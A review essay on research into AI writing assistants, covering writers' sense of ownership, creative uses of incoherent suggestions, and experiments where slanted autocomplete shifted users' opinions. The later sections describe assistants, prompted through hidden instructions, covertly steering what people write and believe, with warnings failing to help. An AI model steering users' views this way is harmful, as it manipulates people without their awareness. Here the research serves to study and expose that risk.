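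Most people still signed the cards. For each kind of AI card, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI as an author. Seventeen said that labeling AI-assisted text should not be mandatory, and one reason they gave was that recipients might take offense. In a second experiment, 96 people received cards supposedly written by either an AI or a human ghostwriter. When they thought the ghostwriter was human, they were more inclined to say the card belonged to the ghostwriter, and the gap between who they felt owned the card and whom they named as its author was larger. People are therefore willing to sign text they do not feel they own whether an AI or a human wrote it.

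The question about whom a text "should" belong to may have measured people's sense of fairness as much as their feelings. The postcards also described a trip nobody had taken, so participants had little personal experience to protect. The experiment still shows why a person's name on a text is poor evidence that they felt in charge of writing it.

The postcard results seem to conflict with the experiment by Lehmann and colleagues. In that experiment, people felt more like authors when choosing phrases from a list than when correcting text that the model kept adding, but with the postcards, editing gave more control than choosing. This is probably because the list offered a new choice every few words, in a text the person had begun, while the postcard offered one choice among three finished texts. If so, the number of decisions left to the writer matters more than whether the writer chooses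 or edits.

### Sentences, paragraphs and prompts

Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how much text the assistant offered at a time. Each of 131 people wrote argumentative pieces under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with next-sentence suggestions, and with next-paragraph suggestions. They shared their screens on video calls while writing so the researchers could check that they worked alone. Pressing Tab brought up five suggestions, which people could reject, or accept and then edit.

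Paragraph suggestions improved the quality of the writing and increased the number of words people wrote per minute, especially for people who did not write regularly. Sentence suggestions did not significantly improve either, and Dhillon and colleagues think they may have interrupted people too often, making them switch back and forth between their own thoughts and the tool's suggestions. Help from the assistant moderately reduced people's satisfaction and sense of ownership. Although paragraph suggestions were more useful, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) notes that they also reduced ownership more than sentence suggestions did.

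These people were gatekeepers in Hwang and colleagues' sense. They decided when to ask, which suggestion to use and what to change, but still felt that the text was less their own. As the interviews suggest, writers may need the final say to feel ownership, but having it does not seem to be enough.

In a chat, the writer contributes mainly through the prompt, the instructions and details typed in before the model writes. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested how much prompt length matters. People either wrote a story of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, or wrote a prompt of a set length that GPT-3.5 turned into such a story. Thirty-one people took part in the first experiment and 34 others in the second. The table gives their average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

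| What the person wrote | Ownership, first experiment | Ownership, second experiment | Mental demand, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | | 1.61 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | | 2.68 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | | 4.70 | |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | | 4.54 | |
| The whole story, without AI | 6.29 | 6.19 | 4.10 |

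Lengthening the prompt from three words to a short paragraph raised people's sense of ownership by 2.1 points. Making it as long as the story added only 0.7 points and increased the average time people spent from 3.9 minutes to 8.4. Even longer prompts did not increase ownership further. People whose prompts were at least as long as the finished story still rated their ownership about 1.5 points lower than people writing alone did, although the longest prompts in the first experiment were nearly as demanding as writing the story.

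Joshi and Vogel think the increase occurred because longer prompts took more thought and contained more of the plot, so the story resembled them more closely. The remaining gap fits what the novelist told Reza and colleagues, since a person can supply every event in a story without writing its sentences. The gap is probably larger than it would be in everyday use, because people in the study could submit only one prompt and could not edit the result. Making people hold down the button to submit a short prompt led them to write longer ones, but Joshi and Vogel did not measure whether this increased ownership.

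All these experiments used models from before 2025, whose suggestions people often had reason to reject or rewrite. Better models will not necessarily restore writers' sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel mention an earlier tool, Metaphoria, which suggested metaphors to people writing poems. People felt less ownership of their poems when they used it, especially when its suggestions were very good, perhaps because good suggestions left them less to do.

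### Why headline writers reported no loss of control

*Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2023) found no such loss in an experiment where 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing each produced headlines for 20 news articles. One group of ten wrote without AI. The second group chose from three headlines by GPT-3.5 for each article. The third picked keywords for the model to emphasize before choosing, and the fourth did the same but could also edit the headline. Twenty other people with headline experience ranked the results against the published headlines and ones the model wrote unaided.

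| | By hand | Choose | Keywords, then choose | Keywords, choose, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Minutes spent creating 20 headlines | 37 | 11 | 14 | 33 |
| Average rank (1 best, 6 worst) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Neither control nor trust differed significantly between the groups. Ding and colleagues conclude that AI assistance did not reduce people's sense of control, but they also give good reasons to doubt this. They measured control by asking people whether they could influence the final headlines, and everyone could, if only by choosing one. Each person also used only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. The people who wrote the postcards and the argumentative pieces tried every condition, which makes differences easier to notice.

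The trust question had a similar flaw. It asked people whether they had trusted the system to help them create high-quality headlines, and the highest average came from the group whose system offered no AI help, so that group's ratings could not have measured trust in AI. With only ten people in each group and answers this varied, the experiment would also usually have missed a real difference of half a point, so it cannot show that there was no difference.

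The task may also explain part of the result. Nine of the ten people who could edit did so at least once, but their changes were mostly minor, such as replacing "the state's" with "New Mexico". Ding and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought much about control because the system did well without it. Headline writers also summarize someone else's article in a few words, following conventions that leave little room for a personal voice. According to Reza and colleagues, people delegate this kind of text without regret. Researchers who ran a headline experiment with better questions and more people might still find only a small loss of control, and that result would be weak evidence about memoir writing.

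### Giving up control for speed or quality

The headline experiment also illustrates an objection to this view, that writers may gladly give up control for speed or quality, especially on a deadline. Headlines written by hand took the longest and ranked lowest on average. Letting people edit as well as choose more than doubled the time they spent and did not improve the ranking. The model's unaided headlines averaged 3.2, level with the published ones.

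Li and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Joshi and Vogel summarize, had people write persuasive essays and stories with an AI that acted as either the main writer or an editor. People felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, yet they were willing to give up some of their payment to have AI assistance. This is better evidence that they valued the help than a survey answer would be, because people can say in a survey that AI is useful without giving up any money.

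However, the amount people will pay reflects the benefits and the losses together. Someone who would accept a dollar less might value the time saved at three dollars and the lost ownership at two, while another person making the same offer might value the time at one dollar and ownership at nothing. Their willingness to pay shows that they found the help worth having overall, but not how much they minded losing ownership. The participants were also writing texts that researchers had assigned, and Reza and colleagues found that people give up control most readily when a piece matters little to them. Offering the same exchange to people working on something they had chosen to write would be more revealing.

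Writers can willingly give up some control without contradicting the view that they should be in charge. A novelist who hands over research papers to AI but keeps control of every sentence of a novel is doing what the view recommends. Novelists may also hand over some of the work on a book. Joshi and Vogel note that Rie Kudan used ChatGPT in writing a novel that won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese literary award. A defender of the view would object only if the tool, or someone else, had made the choice for her.

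Some professional writers cannot choose how they use AI. A science fiction writer in Hwang and colleagues' study said that many clients asked them to edit with AI. One client supplied AI-generated text and wanted the writer to add a "human voice". Writers in the study also feared that clients would come to see writing as easy work. When a client sets the price and the method, a writer's use of AI reflects the client's preferences and may reveal little about the writer's own.

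The objection is stronger when it concerns people who struggle to write. In Dhillon and colleagues' experiment, people who did not write regularly benefited most from paragraph suggestions. For someone who needs to complain to a landlord, a clear letter may matter far more than a feeling of ownership, and a tool that withheld whole paragraphs to protect that feeling would serve them badly. The case for keeping the writer in control can accommodate this person only if control includes the freedom to let the tool write nearly everything.

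People need to know what they are giving up to make such an exchange well. A writer who means to delegate only the wording of a paragraph may also hand over part of the argument, and those who think AI assistants influence writers without their knowledge would expect the writer not to notice.

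## The case for using incoherent suggestions

The arguments for matching trust to reliability and for keeping control concern how good the text is and who decided what went into it. A third view is that a suggestion can help through what it makes the writer think of. On this view, a suggestion that makes no sense and is deleted at once has still helped if it leads to a better sentence.

The novelist Robin Sloan made an early case for incoherent suggestions in *Writing with the machine*, in May 2016. He had built a tool that completed sentences in a text editor, using a small neural network he had trained on old science fiction magazines. He compared it to "a deranged but very well-read parrot on your shoulder". He wanted to make writing harder and the results weirder, though he admitted that the effects did not yet justify the effort of using the tool.

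Writers may find a coherent suggestion unusable, yet keep an incoherent one word for word because it is funny. They report benefiting from both unusable and incoherent suggestions, but for different reasons.

### Four novelists and GPT-2

Calderwood, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *How Novelists Use Generative Language Models*, watched four published novelists work with GPT-2 for about an hour each. Three of them had never used such a tool. They wrote on two websites. On Talk to Transformer, the writer typed a passage and pressed a button, and the model added a continuation of about the same length, which the writer could not edit. On Write With Transformer, the Tab key brought up three options, usually of one to ten words, and the one the writer chose became ordinary, editable text. Each novelist did four tasks:

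| Task | Website | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Try out the tools | Both | 2–10 |
| Write the best original fiction they could | Both, switching at will | 10–20 |
| Work on a problem in a piece they had already begun | Either | 10–30 |
| Write the best fiction they could, using a suggestion at least every other sentence | Write With Transformer | 10–20 |

All four writers preferred Write With Transformer for their original piece, mostly because the longer continuations were more random and harder to control. They often requested another suggestion when they disliked the first, and a quarter of all requests were repeats at the same point in the text.

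Everyone complained that the tools' suggestions strayed from the story. GPT-2 tended to switch to the first person in stories told in the second or third. For one writer's sentence about a man named Harold sitting on a hotel bed, one suggestion described a bedsheet "which had stood the woman who would one day become his", and another put a picture of his late son in front of him. Writers often found new characters like these interesting, especially relatives, and said they had not planned to take the story in that direction.

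W4, a novelist in a study by Calderwood and colleagues, gave the clearest account of how a bad suggestion could help. He compared asking for a suggestion to flipping a coin, which makes you realize which side you hope for, wherever the coin lands. He rejected more suggestions than any other participant, yet he was generally the most positive about the tool's ability to help him work out what he wanted to write. Using acceptance rates to measure satisfaction would have wrongly ranked him as the least satisfied user.

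The novelists followed the tool's suggestions more readily when they had no prior plan. In the second and fourth tasks, they laughed at unexpected characters and plot turns and changed their stories to fit them, but they were less willing to do this with a piece they had already begun. The second task is the fairer comparison because the fourth required them to use suggestions. Even in the second, though, writers had less to lose by changing a story they had only just started. W4, who usually started with a list of "points to hit", saw little use for the tool in generating plots. A surprising plot turn is more useful to a writer who has no preference, unlike a coin flip, which helps someone who has one without quite knowing it.

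Incoherent suggestions were often useless. The novelist W3 compared writing with GPT-2 to improvised comedy, where performers follow the "yes, and" rule of accepting what a partner has established and adding to it. GPT-2 kept breaking this rule by producing text that didn't fit the facts of the story, and W3 did not find that text constructive.

### Learning from a wrong version

A wrong suggestion can also show writers what they have left out. The journalist and novelist Vauhini Vara used GPT-3 to write about her sister, who had died of cancer. One early continuation ended with the sister cured and "doing great now". RealClearInvestigations' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023) includes Vara's account of realizing that she had to tell the model about the death. She added it, along with her grief. The next continuation mentioned the loss, but then turned Vara into a runner raising money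 for a cancer organization. Each time, she deleted the model's text and wrote more of her own. On the fourth or fifth attempt, the model's descriptions of grief began to feel truer.

Readers never saw the deleted text, but it prompted Vara to write things she had not yet put on the page. Some of the model's words survived in the finished essay, "Ghosts", so it is not a pure example of the mechanism. In a passage in Longreads' *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer* (2023), Vara says she thought GPT-3 had written the essay's best lines.

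The sentence about the cured sister was also coherent. It mattered because it was false about something Vara knew and cared about. Even an excellent model can make this kind of error, because it lacks information the writer hasn't given it.

### Explaining a stolen elephant

A strange suggestion can help because the writer has to find a place for it in the story. Singh, Bernal and colleagues call this work an integrative leap in *Where to Hide a Stolen Elephant* (2022). Of the 23 people they studied, nearly half were aged 18 to 22, and most said they struggled with writing. Each person spent about 20 minutes writing a story in a plain editor and about 20 minutes writing another in an editor with suggestions. On request, the second editor showed two continuations, one from a version of GPT-2 adapted to film plots and one from a version adapted to amateur fiction. It also showed photographs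 and played sounds found by searching for keywords from the continuations. The researchers had set the temperature low, which makes a model's output less random, so the strangeness probably came mostly from weak models and a crude keyword search.

One participant was writing about a detective who calls the narrator in because the narrator's sister is in trouble, but the participant didn't know what the sister had done. The editor then showed pictures of elephants and tropical places, for no reason the participant could see. In the next lines, the detective said he suspected the sister of stealing an elephant from a zoo while studying in India. This settled what the sister had done but raised new questions for the narrator, who recalled that she had always loved animals, "especially larger ones", and wondered where she could have left the elephant.

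Another participant had almost finished a story set on a London farm when the editor suggested the line "you are the first human to die on Mars". The participant remarked that this was not very accurate, then moved the story to Mars, rewriting it in four places. A third participant received a fragment about a train to MIT that kept repeating itself. They laughed, said they didn't necessarily need it to be coherent, and were ready to carry on.

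Singh and colleagues suggest that incoherent suggestions work as "useful inefficiencies". A writer can accept a likely next word with one keystroke and no thought, but has to reread and question the draft to fit in an incoherent suggestion. This is a hypothesis they did not test.

Professional writers had similar experiences. Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (*Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, 2022) commissioned 13 published writers to write stories of 1,000 to 1,500 words with Wordcraft, a Google text editor that ran on the language model LaMDA. The writers had eight weeks, kept journals, and decided for themselves how much to use the tool. The science fiction author Ken Liu himself followed the "yes, and" rule that W3 had accused GPT-2 of breaking, and a model's failure to follow the rule matters less when the writer does. By accepting what LaMDA offered and building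 on it, Liu could "force myself to go down routes I wasn't thinking of exploring".

The game writer Aaron Winslow found that his stories were more original and more fun to write when he let Wordcraft guide them than when he brought his own idea. This agrees with what the four novelists did. It is better evidence because Winslow had weeks to try both approaches and didn't have to use any suggestions, although he was still judging his own stories.

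### Suggestions as a constraint

Writers have long set themselves arbitrary rules, such as cutting up existing texts and building new ones from the pieces. Such rules can stop writers from falling back on the sentences they would usually write. The fourth of Calderwood and colleagues' tasks had this effect by requiring novelists to use a suggestion every other sentence, and the novelists most often described the task as fun and challenging. Many learned to let the tool begin a sentence, so that if the suggestion was odd, they could use the rest of the sentence to steer back or follow it.

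Wordcraft tended to repeat itself. When the poet Joseph Mosconi used it, he made a rule of choosing language that led nowhere in the story, and then filled the gaps himself.

Both cases show that writers can put poor suggestions to use. But the model's words stayed in the text each time, so neither case is evidence that deleted suggestions help.

### Fragments and moods

Writers sometimes use only a hint of a suggestion. One of Calderwood and colleagues' novelists asked for the color of the sky and got "dark blue", "yellow" and "a shade of dark". He took the last, even though it was not quite a color. In Singh and colleagues' study, a participant writing about frogs in a parlor got a suggestion that mentioned a bell ringing and a frog holding a tray of other frogs. The participant ignored most of it but began to think about what the parlor would sound like, and wrote of "the ringing and clattering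 of dishes and trays". Another participant turned on the editor's sound, heard something eerie, and used the feeling for a scene where a caller confesses to a murder.

Other people may not be able to see such influence. A participant writing a story about a delayed train read the suggestion "I had been waiting for this moment for years" and then wrote a passage in which a passenger worries about being late. The interviewer saw no connection, but the participant explained that the line had made them think of frustration, and then of someone with an appointment in another city. Singh and colleagues count 47 leaps. In 17 of them the link was indirect in this way, and often they could not have found it without the participant's explanation.

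These accounts call for caution because the interviewers regularly asked people what they were thinking and how they had used a suggestion, and people can usually supply a reason when asked. The frustrated passenger might have appeared without the suggestion, since the train in the story was already late. The elephant is a more convincing example because it is hard to see where else it could have come from.

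Some participants reported benefits even though they used none of the suggestions. One called the suggestions "dumb" but was surprised to feel less stuck than usual. Another compared the relief from the stress of writing to petting a cat. These benefits may be real, but something other than a writing assistant could have provided them.

### Rough suggestions by design

GPT-2 produced incoherent text because of its limitations, but by 2024 designers who wanted incoherent suggestions had to create them on purpose. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, gave 27 creative writers, mostly students or recent graduates, an editor that ran on GPT-3.5 and offered two kinds of suggestion. One was a fluent continuation. The other joined four fragments of up to 15 words each: a plot development, a detail of the setting, a harmless event in the background and a joking continuation. The fragments made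 sense individually but not together, so the writer had to select and rewrite. The writers worked on a short story for about an hour and could get suggestions only after writing 150 words or spending 15 minutes on it.

On average, writers kept 60% of the words from fluent suggestions in their final text, compared with 16% from rough ones. They also made nearly twice as many edits to the rough suggestions and felt more need to rewrite them. The design explains part of this difference, because a writer who kept one of the four fragments in full would have had to delete the other three, retaining only about 25% of the suggestion. The figures show that writers used parts of the rough suggestions rather than the whole, but they don't measure how much thought writers put into what they kept.

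One writer used the rough suggestions as a "launch pad" and rewrote the ideas completely in their own words. Another never kept any of the suggested text but said it "did help me think about what I wanted", much as the coin flip helped W4. A third liked seeing what the tool came up with, even when they erased it, because it offered good sensory details and ideas. By contrast, writers tended to use the fluent suggestions when they were stuck for wording, and changed them less.

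One participant, W13, accidentally found a use for even an error message while writing about an AI character. W13 took the ellipses that separated the fragments as part of the character's voice. When a request failed and the editor printed "Text generation failed. Try again!", W13 left the message in the story, and the narrator responded by admitting to being new to this particular brand of AI. The message worked because the story happened to be about a machine. W13 still preferred the fluent suggestions overall because they were easier to rework.

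Incoherent suggestions still need to be readable. Zhou and Sterman's first version removed punctuation and capital letters to produce long, ungrammatical sentences, but they dropped it because early testers found it too hard to read. The version that worked was easy to read but incoherent. They had also hoped that rewriting would give writers a stronger sense of ownership, but they found only weak correlations and concluded that the relationship was still unclear.

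### What the writers found unhelpful

Four of Singh and colleagues' 23 participants did not visibly use any suggestion, and four said that suggestions distracted them from their own ideas. Others liked a suggestion but decided not to do the work it required. One was tempted by a line about monster hunters but was short of time, and another rejected a "fun, weird, crazy" idea as too much effort to fit in. A third was impressed by a mention of cryogenic sleep, but it came at the wrong point in the story. On average, people wrote 229 words with suggestions and 296 without, though they also spent more time talking to the interviewer when they had suggestions.

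The professionals using Wordcraft, by contrast, often found its suggestions not strange enough. They found its default voice bland, and many complained of having to read dozens of suggestions to find a good one. The novelist Yudhanjaya Wijeratne invented a town whose heroes were cartographers and builders, but the tool kept turning them into warriors fighting invaders. When Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas wrote a romance between two women, it kept suggesting a male character. Sloan, also among the 13 professionals, had once wanted a writing tool that was like a deranged parrot. He asked why he should use one that would only "inject a few details I might have come up with on my own". Mosconi told the researchers that he preferred GPT-2 to newer models because its mistakes were the interesting part.

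These complaints suggest that developers who reduce incoherence may increase cliché, or the reverse. They also cast doubt on how far the case for incoherent suggestions applies to current assistants, which rarely produce nonsense unless someone asks for it, as Zhou and Sterman did in their instructions to GPT-3.5. But deliberately odd text from a fluent model may be odd in predictable ways, and none of these studies compared it with accidentally odd text.

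Some researchers see incoherence as a fault to fix. Katy Gero (2023), who had worked on the study of the four novelists, noted in her doctoral thesis that suggested sentences were repeatedly nonsensical, inconsistent with the text or off the writer's intended course. She therefore built tools for narrower tasks, such as extending a metaphor or explaining a technical topic, where the model could produce coherent, usable suggestions. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the value of incoherence depends on the task. A writer explaining how a vaccine works knows roughly what the next sentence should do, so an unrelated suggestion will not help.

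This evidence comes from four small, mostly qualitative studies of models that are now old. The studies involved 67 people in total, many of them students, and relied heavily on participants' accounts of their own thinking. None had outside readers judge the finished stories, and none compared incoherent suggestions with other interruptions, such as random dictionary words. One of Singh and colleagues' participants compared using the editor to going for a walk to find inspiration, but the studies cannot show whether it worked any better than a walk. They do show that some writers, including accomplished ones, find uses for bad suggestions that an acceptance rate would not reveal.

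### Trusting an assistant only to be cheap

On this view, a writer can use an assistant constantly without believing that it is reliable. W4 had little reason to expect a good sentence from GPT-2, but he needed only to believe that asking would take little effort and that he could throw the result away. Calderwood and colleagues drew the same lesson for designers, recommending that tools offer many suggestions, make them easy to replace and require very little effort for each request.

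The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. If each request costs the writer c seconds, and a share p of requests leads to something worth b seconds of the writer's time, asking is worthwhile when

p × b > c

Singh and colleagues' participants received 162 sets of suggestions and made 47 visible leaps, about one for every three or four sets. If waiting for a set and reading it took 15 seconds, an invented figure, each leap would have taken about 52 seconds, plus the time needed to work it into the story. A professional who had to read three dozen Wordcraft suggestions at the same pace to find a good one would have spent nine minutes. A writer facing a blank page might accept that delay, but one in the middle of a good paragraph would not. A low rate of useful suggestions is therefore tolerable as long as each one takes little time and attention, so an unreliable assistant can be worth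 consulting, but a slow or distracting one may not be.

Using incoherent suggestions could be seen as a special case of matching trust to reliability. A writer might learn to trust GPT-2 for surprises and distrust it for plot, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. But a poor continuation of a story is less of a failure than a wrong correction to a date, because the writer can delete the continuation in a few seconds, while accepting the wrong date can do harm.

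The second condition, that the writer can throw the output away, may not be met even when the writer deletes the text. Vara could safely discard the sentence about her sister's recovery because she knew what had really happened. A writer who reads a false but plausible claim about an unfamiliar subject may delete the sentence and still remember the claim. Fiction carries less of this risk, but a suggestion can still displace something the writer would have preferred. In the plain editor, 10 of Singh and colleagues' participants visibly drew on their own memories, surroundings, or books and shows they knew. Five of those 10 did not do so when they had suggestions, and built their stories around the suggestions instead. Some of the five might have stopped anyway, since a second story on a different prompt may not call up memories in the same way. But if the suggestions did displace the memories,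 deleting the suggested words would not have brought the memories back.

The coin flip has the same weakness, since it works only if the writer's reaction reveals a preference they already had. A writer who dislikes a suggestion and writes the opposite will feel that they have discovered what they wanted, but the suggestion may have determined which question they were answering.

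## The case that writers are steered without noticing

On this view, suggestions do change what writers think of, as they did for the author of the stolen-elephant story, but writers usually cannot tell when it has happened. The argument has five steps:

1. Writers can reject or edit every suggestion, so they feel in control of the text.
2. They do not choose which ideas the assistant shows them.
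3. Reading a suggestion takes time and attention that they would otherwise have spent thinking of an idea.
4. They keep suggestions they agree with, and they can agree with many ideas they would never have raised.
5. The ideas they are shown therefore set much of the text's direction, while each decision feels free.

The argument depends most on the claim that reading a suggestion interferes with the writer's own thinking. Otherwise it would hardly matter who chose the suggestions, because a writer can always ignore them and type something else. Most of the evidence comes from opinion writing, where researchers can easily tell which side a text takes.

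### An assistant that argues one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without suggestions. The others saw inline suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue that social media is good (508 people) or bad (491). A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after a person stopped typing, and they could press Tab to accept it one word at a time.

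To slant the suggestions, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the person's text, directing the model to explain why social media was good or bad. But when people argued strongly for the other side, the model tended to follow them, so the researchers added a hidden reminder just before the person's latest sentence. In the end, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

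Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the replies. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good for society, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Haste explains part of this effect, which was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

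In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinion toward its own side by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

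Writers' answers about whether the assistant influenced them are weaker evidence than they seem. If an assistant leads 10 more people in every 100 to say that social media is good, most of the 100 might have given the same answer without it, and they would be right to say it had not changed their minds. Their answers about whether the suggestions were balanced are more convincing, because everyone received lopsided suggestions.

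### Replications and warnings

In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two further experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, and had a stronger effect than the list.

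Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggested words. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. But people who refuse suggestions probably disagree with them more often than others do, which would make the shift harder to detect.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved toward its position, while those of the control group did not. Warning some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others immediately afterwards.

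These experiments replicate the 2023 study with newer models and other topics, but they are not independent of it, because four of the six authors worked on both. Both experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so the shift may have faded within days.

Warnings can make AI less persuasive in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a view that most economists reject. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had first read that its training data favored the opposing party. But ChatGPT was openly trying to change their minds, and the warning linked it to their political opponents. Someone using inline suggestions is trying to finish a sentence and may not think of a suggestion as an argument to resist.

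### The stages of reactive writing

Jakesch and colleagues' experiment showed that slanted suggestions influence writers, but not how. To find out, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain for *Reactive Writers*. Each had just written about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. The researchers replayed the person's session, showing the text, the cursor and every suggestion as it had appeared, and paused to ask what the person had been thinking or had planned to write. People may still invent reasons when asked, but the replay tied each answer to a specific moment in the session.

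Bhat and colleagues found that people responded to suggested ideas more than they generated their own. The researchers call this reactive writing and divide it into three stages.

First, the assistant's suggestions capture writers' attention. Participant P7 was planning to write about finding people who shared their interests and hobbies when the assistant's text appeared. P6, a trained writer, described pausing to compose the next thought and seeing a sentence appear: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

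In the second stage, agreement-governed inclusion, people decided whether to keep a suggestion mainly by whether they agreed with it. Some kept text that merely did not contradict what they planned to say. P15 had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". P15 could agree with every sentence of such an essay even though its emphasis was the opposite of what they had intended.

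People did reject suggestions that were too negative, did not sound like them or described things they had not experienced. This ruled out sentences they could not endorse, but it did not require them to ask what they most wanted to say.

In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, people shortened accepted text, replaced "however" with "but" and added examples from their own lives. P7, unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society". Elsewhere, P7 wrote about personal experience to explain a suggested sentence. The most personal part of an essay could therefore support an idea that came from the assistant. Some fiction writers in Zhou and Sterman's experiment with fluent and rough suggestions also kept a suggestion's central idea and rewrote its style, though others kept the wording and dropped the idea.

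Rejected suggestions also influenced what two participants argued about, though both kept their own opinions. P5, who was critical of social media, noticed that the suggestions were positive and decided not to rely on them, but one still made P5 want to argue against its point. P12 likewise took up a suggested topic but wrote about it from the negative side.

Participants still felt in control. P7 said they had not been influenced, because they had rejected some of the suggestions. This shows that P7 controlled which sentences went into the essay, but not that they controlled which ideas came up. P2 saw in the replay that the essay had moved away from their original neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could always have changed it back.

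### Topics suggested and topics written

Bhat and colleagues also reanalyzed 1,291 logged sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, 462 of them without AI. Because the data come from that experiment, the analysis is not a second demonstration of the effect. They used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness and global connections.

The timings support the claim about attention. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that people spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating them.

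The table shows how the topics people saw were related to the topics they wrote about, first for the whole essay and then for only the words they typed themselves.

| | Whole essay | Words the person typed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |
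| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions rises by 1 percentage point | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |

If 20% of people would write about loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that share to about 50%. When only the words people typed themselves are counted, the odds are multiplied by 1.65, which would raise the share from 20% to about 29%.

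These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continues what the person has typed, so someone already writing about loneliness will see more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favorable one wrote more about global connections and friends and family. So the slanted suggestions did change the topics of the finished essays. The evidence that they also changed what people typed themselves is weaker, because it rests on the correlations and the interviews.

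### How the writer looks to readers

AI assistance can also change how a writer comes across. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in Britain to each respond to three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the original paragraph, and the writers edited it until it reflected their opinion. Nobody had told the models to favor a side. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

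The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred 63% of all the AI paragraphs to their own. Readers, however, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic on 100-point scales when they used AI. The writers also seemed less angry and much better educated. These differences shrank but remained when the model had the person's full paragraph to work from.

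In later experiments, readers trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more and found their paragraphs slightly more persuasive. Both effects were stronger where the AI had changed readers' impressions more.

Writers were happy to seem clearer but generally did not want to seem more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues warned another group about such effects, including AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of these effects probably does not explain the preference. But writers could believe a general warning and still not notice that a particular paragraph overstates their opinion.

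Some writers may also accept a more extreme version of their views in exchange for better prose. When the researchers generated several paragraphs and picked the one predicted to match the writer's stance most closely, the added extremity fell by more than half. The share of writers who preferred the AI's version also fell, from 59% to 49%, probably because the text seemed less clear and confident. Writers who choose a paragraph for its confidence are still making their own choice, even if they would prefer it to be less extreme.

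It is also possible that some of the AI paragraphs reflected people's opinions more accurately than their own writing did. Röttger and colleagues compared the AI paragraphs with what people had written, not with what they believed. In about half the cases where people preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better. Someone who had expressed a strong opinion weakly might seem more extreme in the AI's version because the AI expressed that opinion well.

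### Assistants that nobody slanted

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, so their results do not show what an ordinary assistant does. Results from Röttger and colleagues and from two other 2026 studies suggest that ordinary assistants also change how opinions come across.

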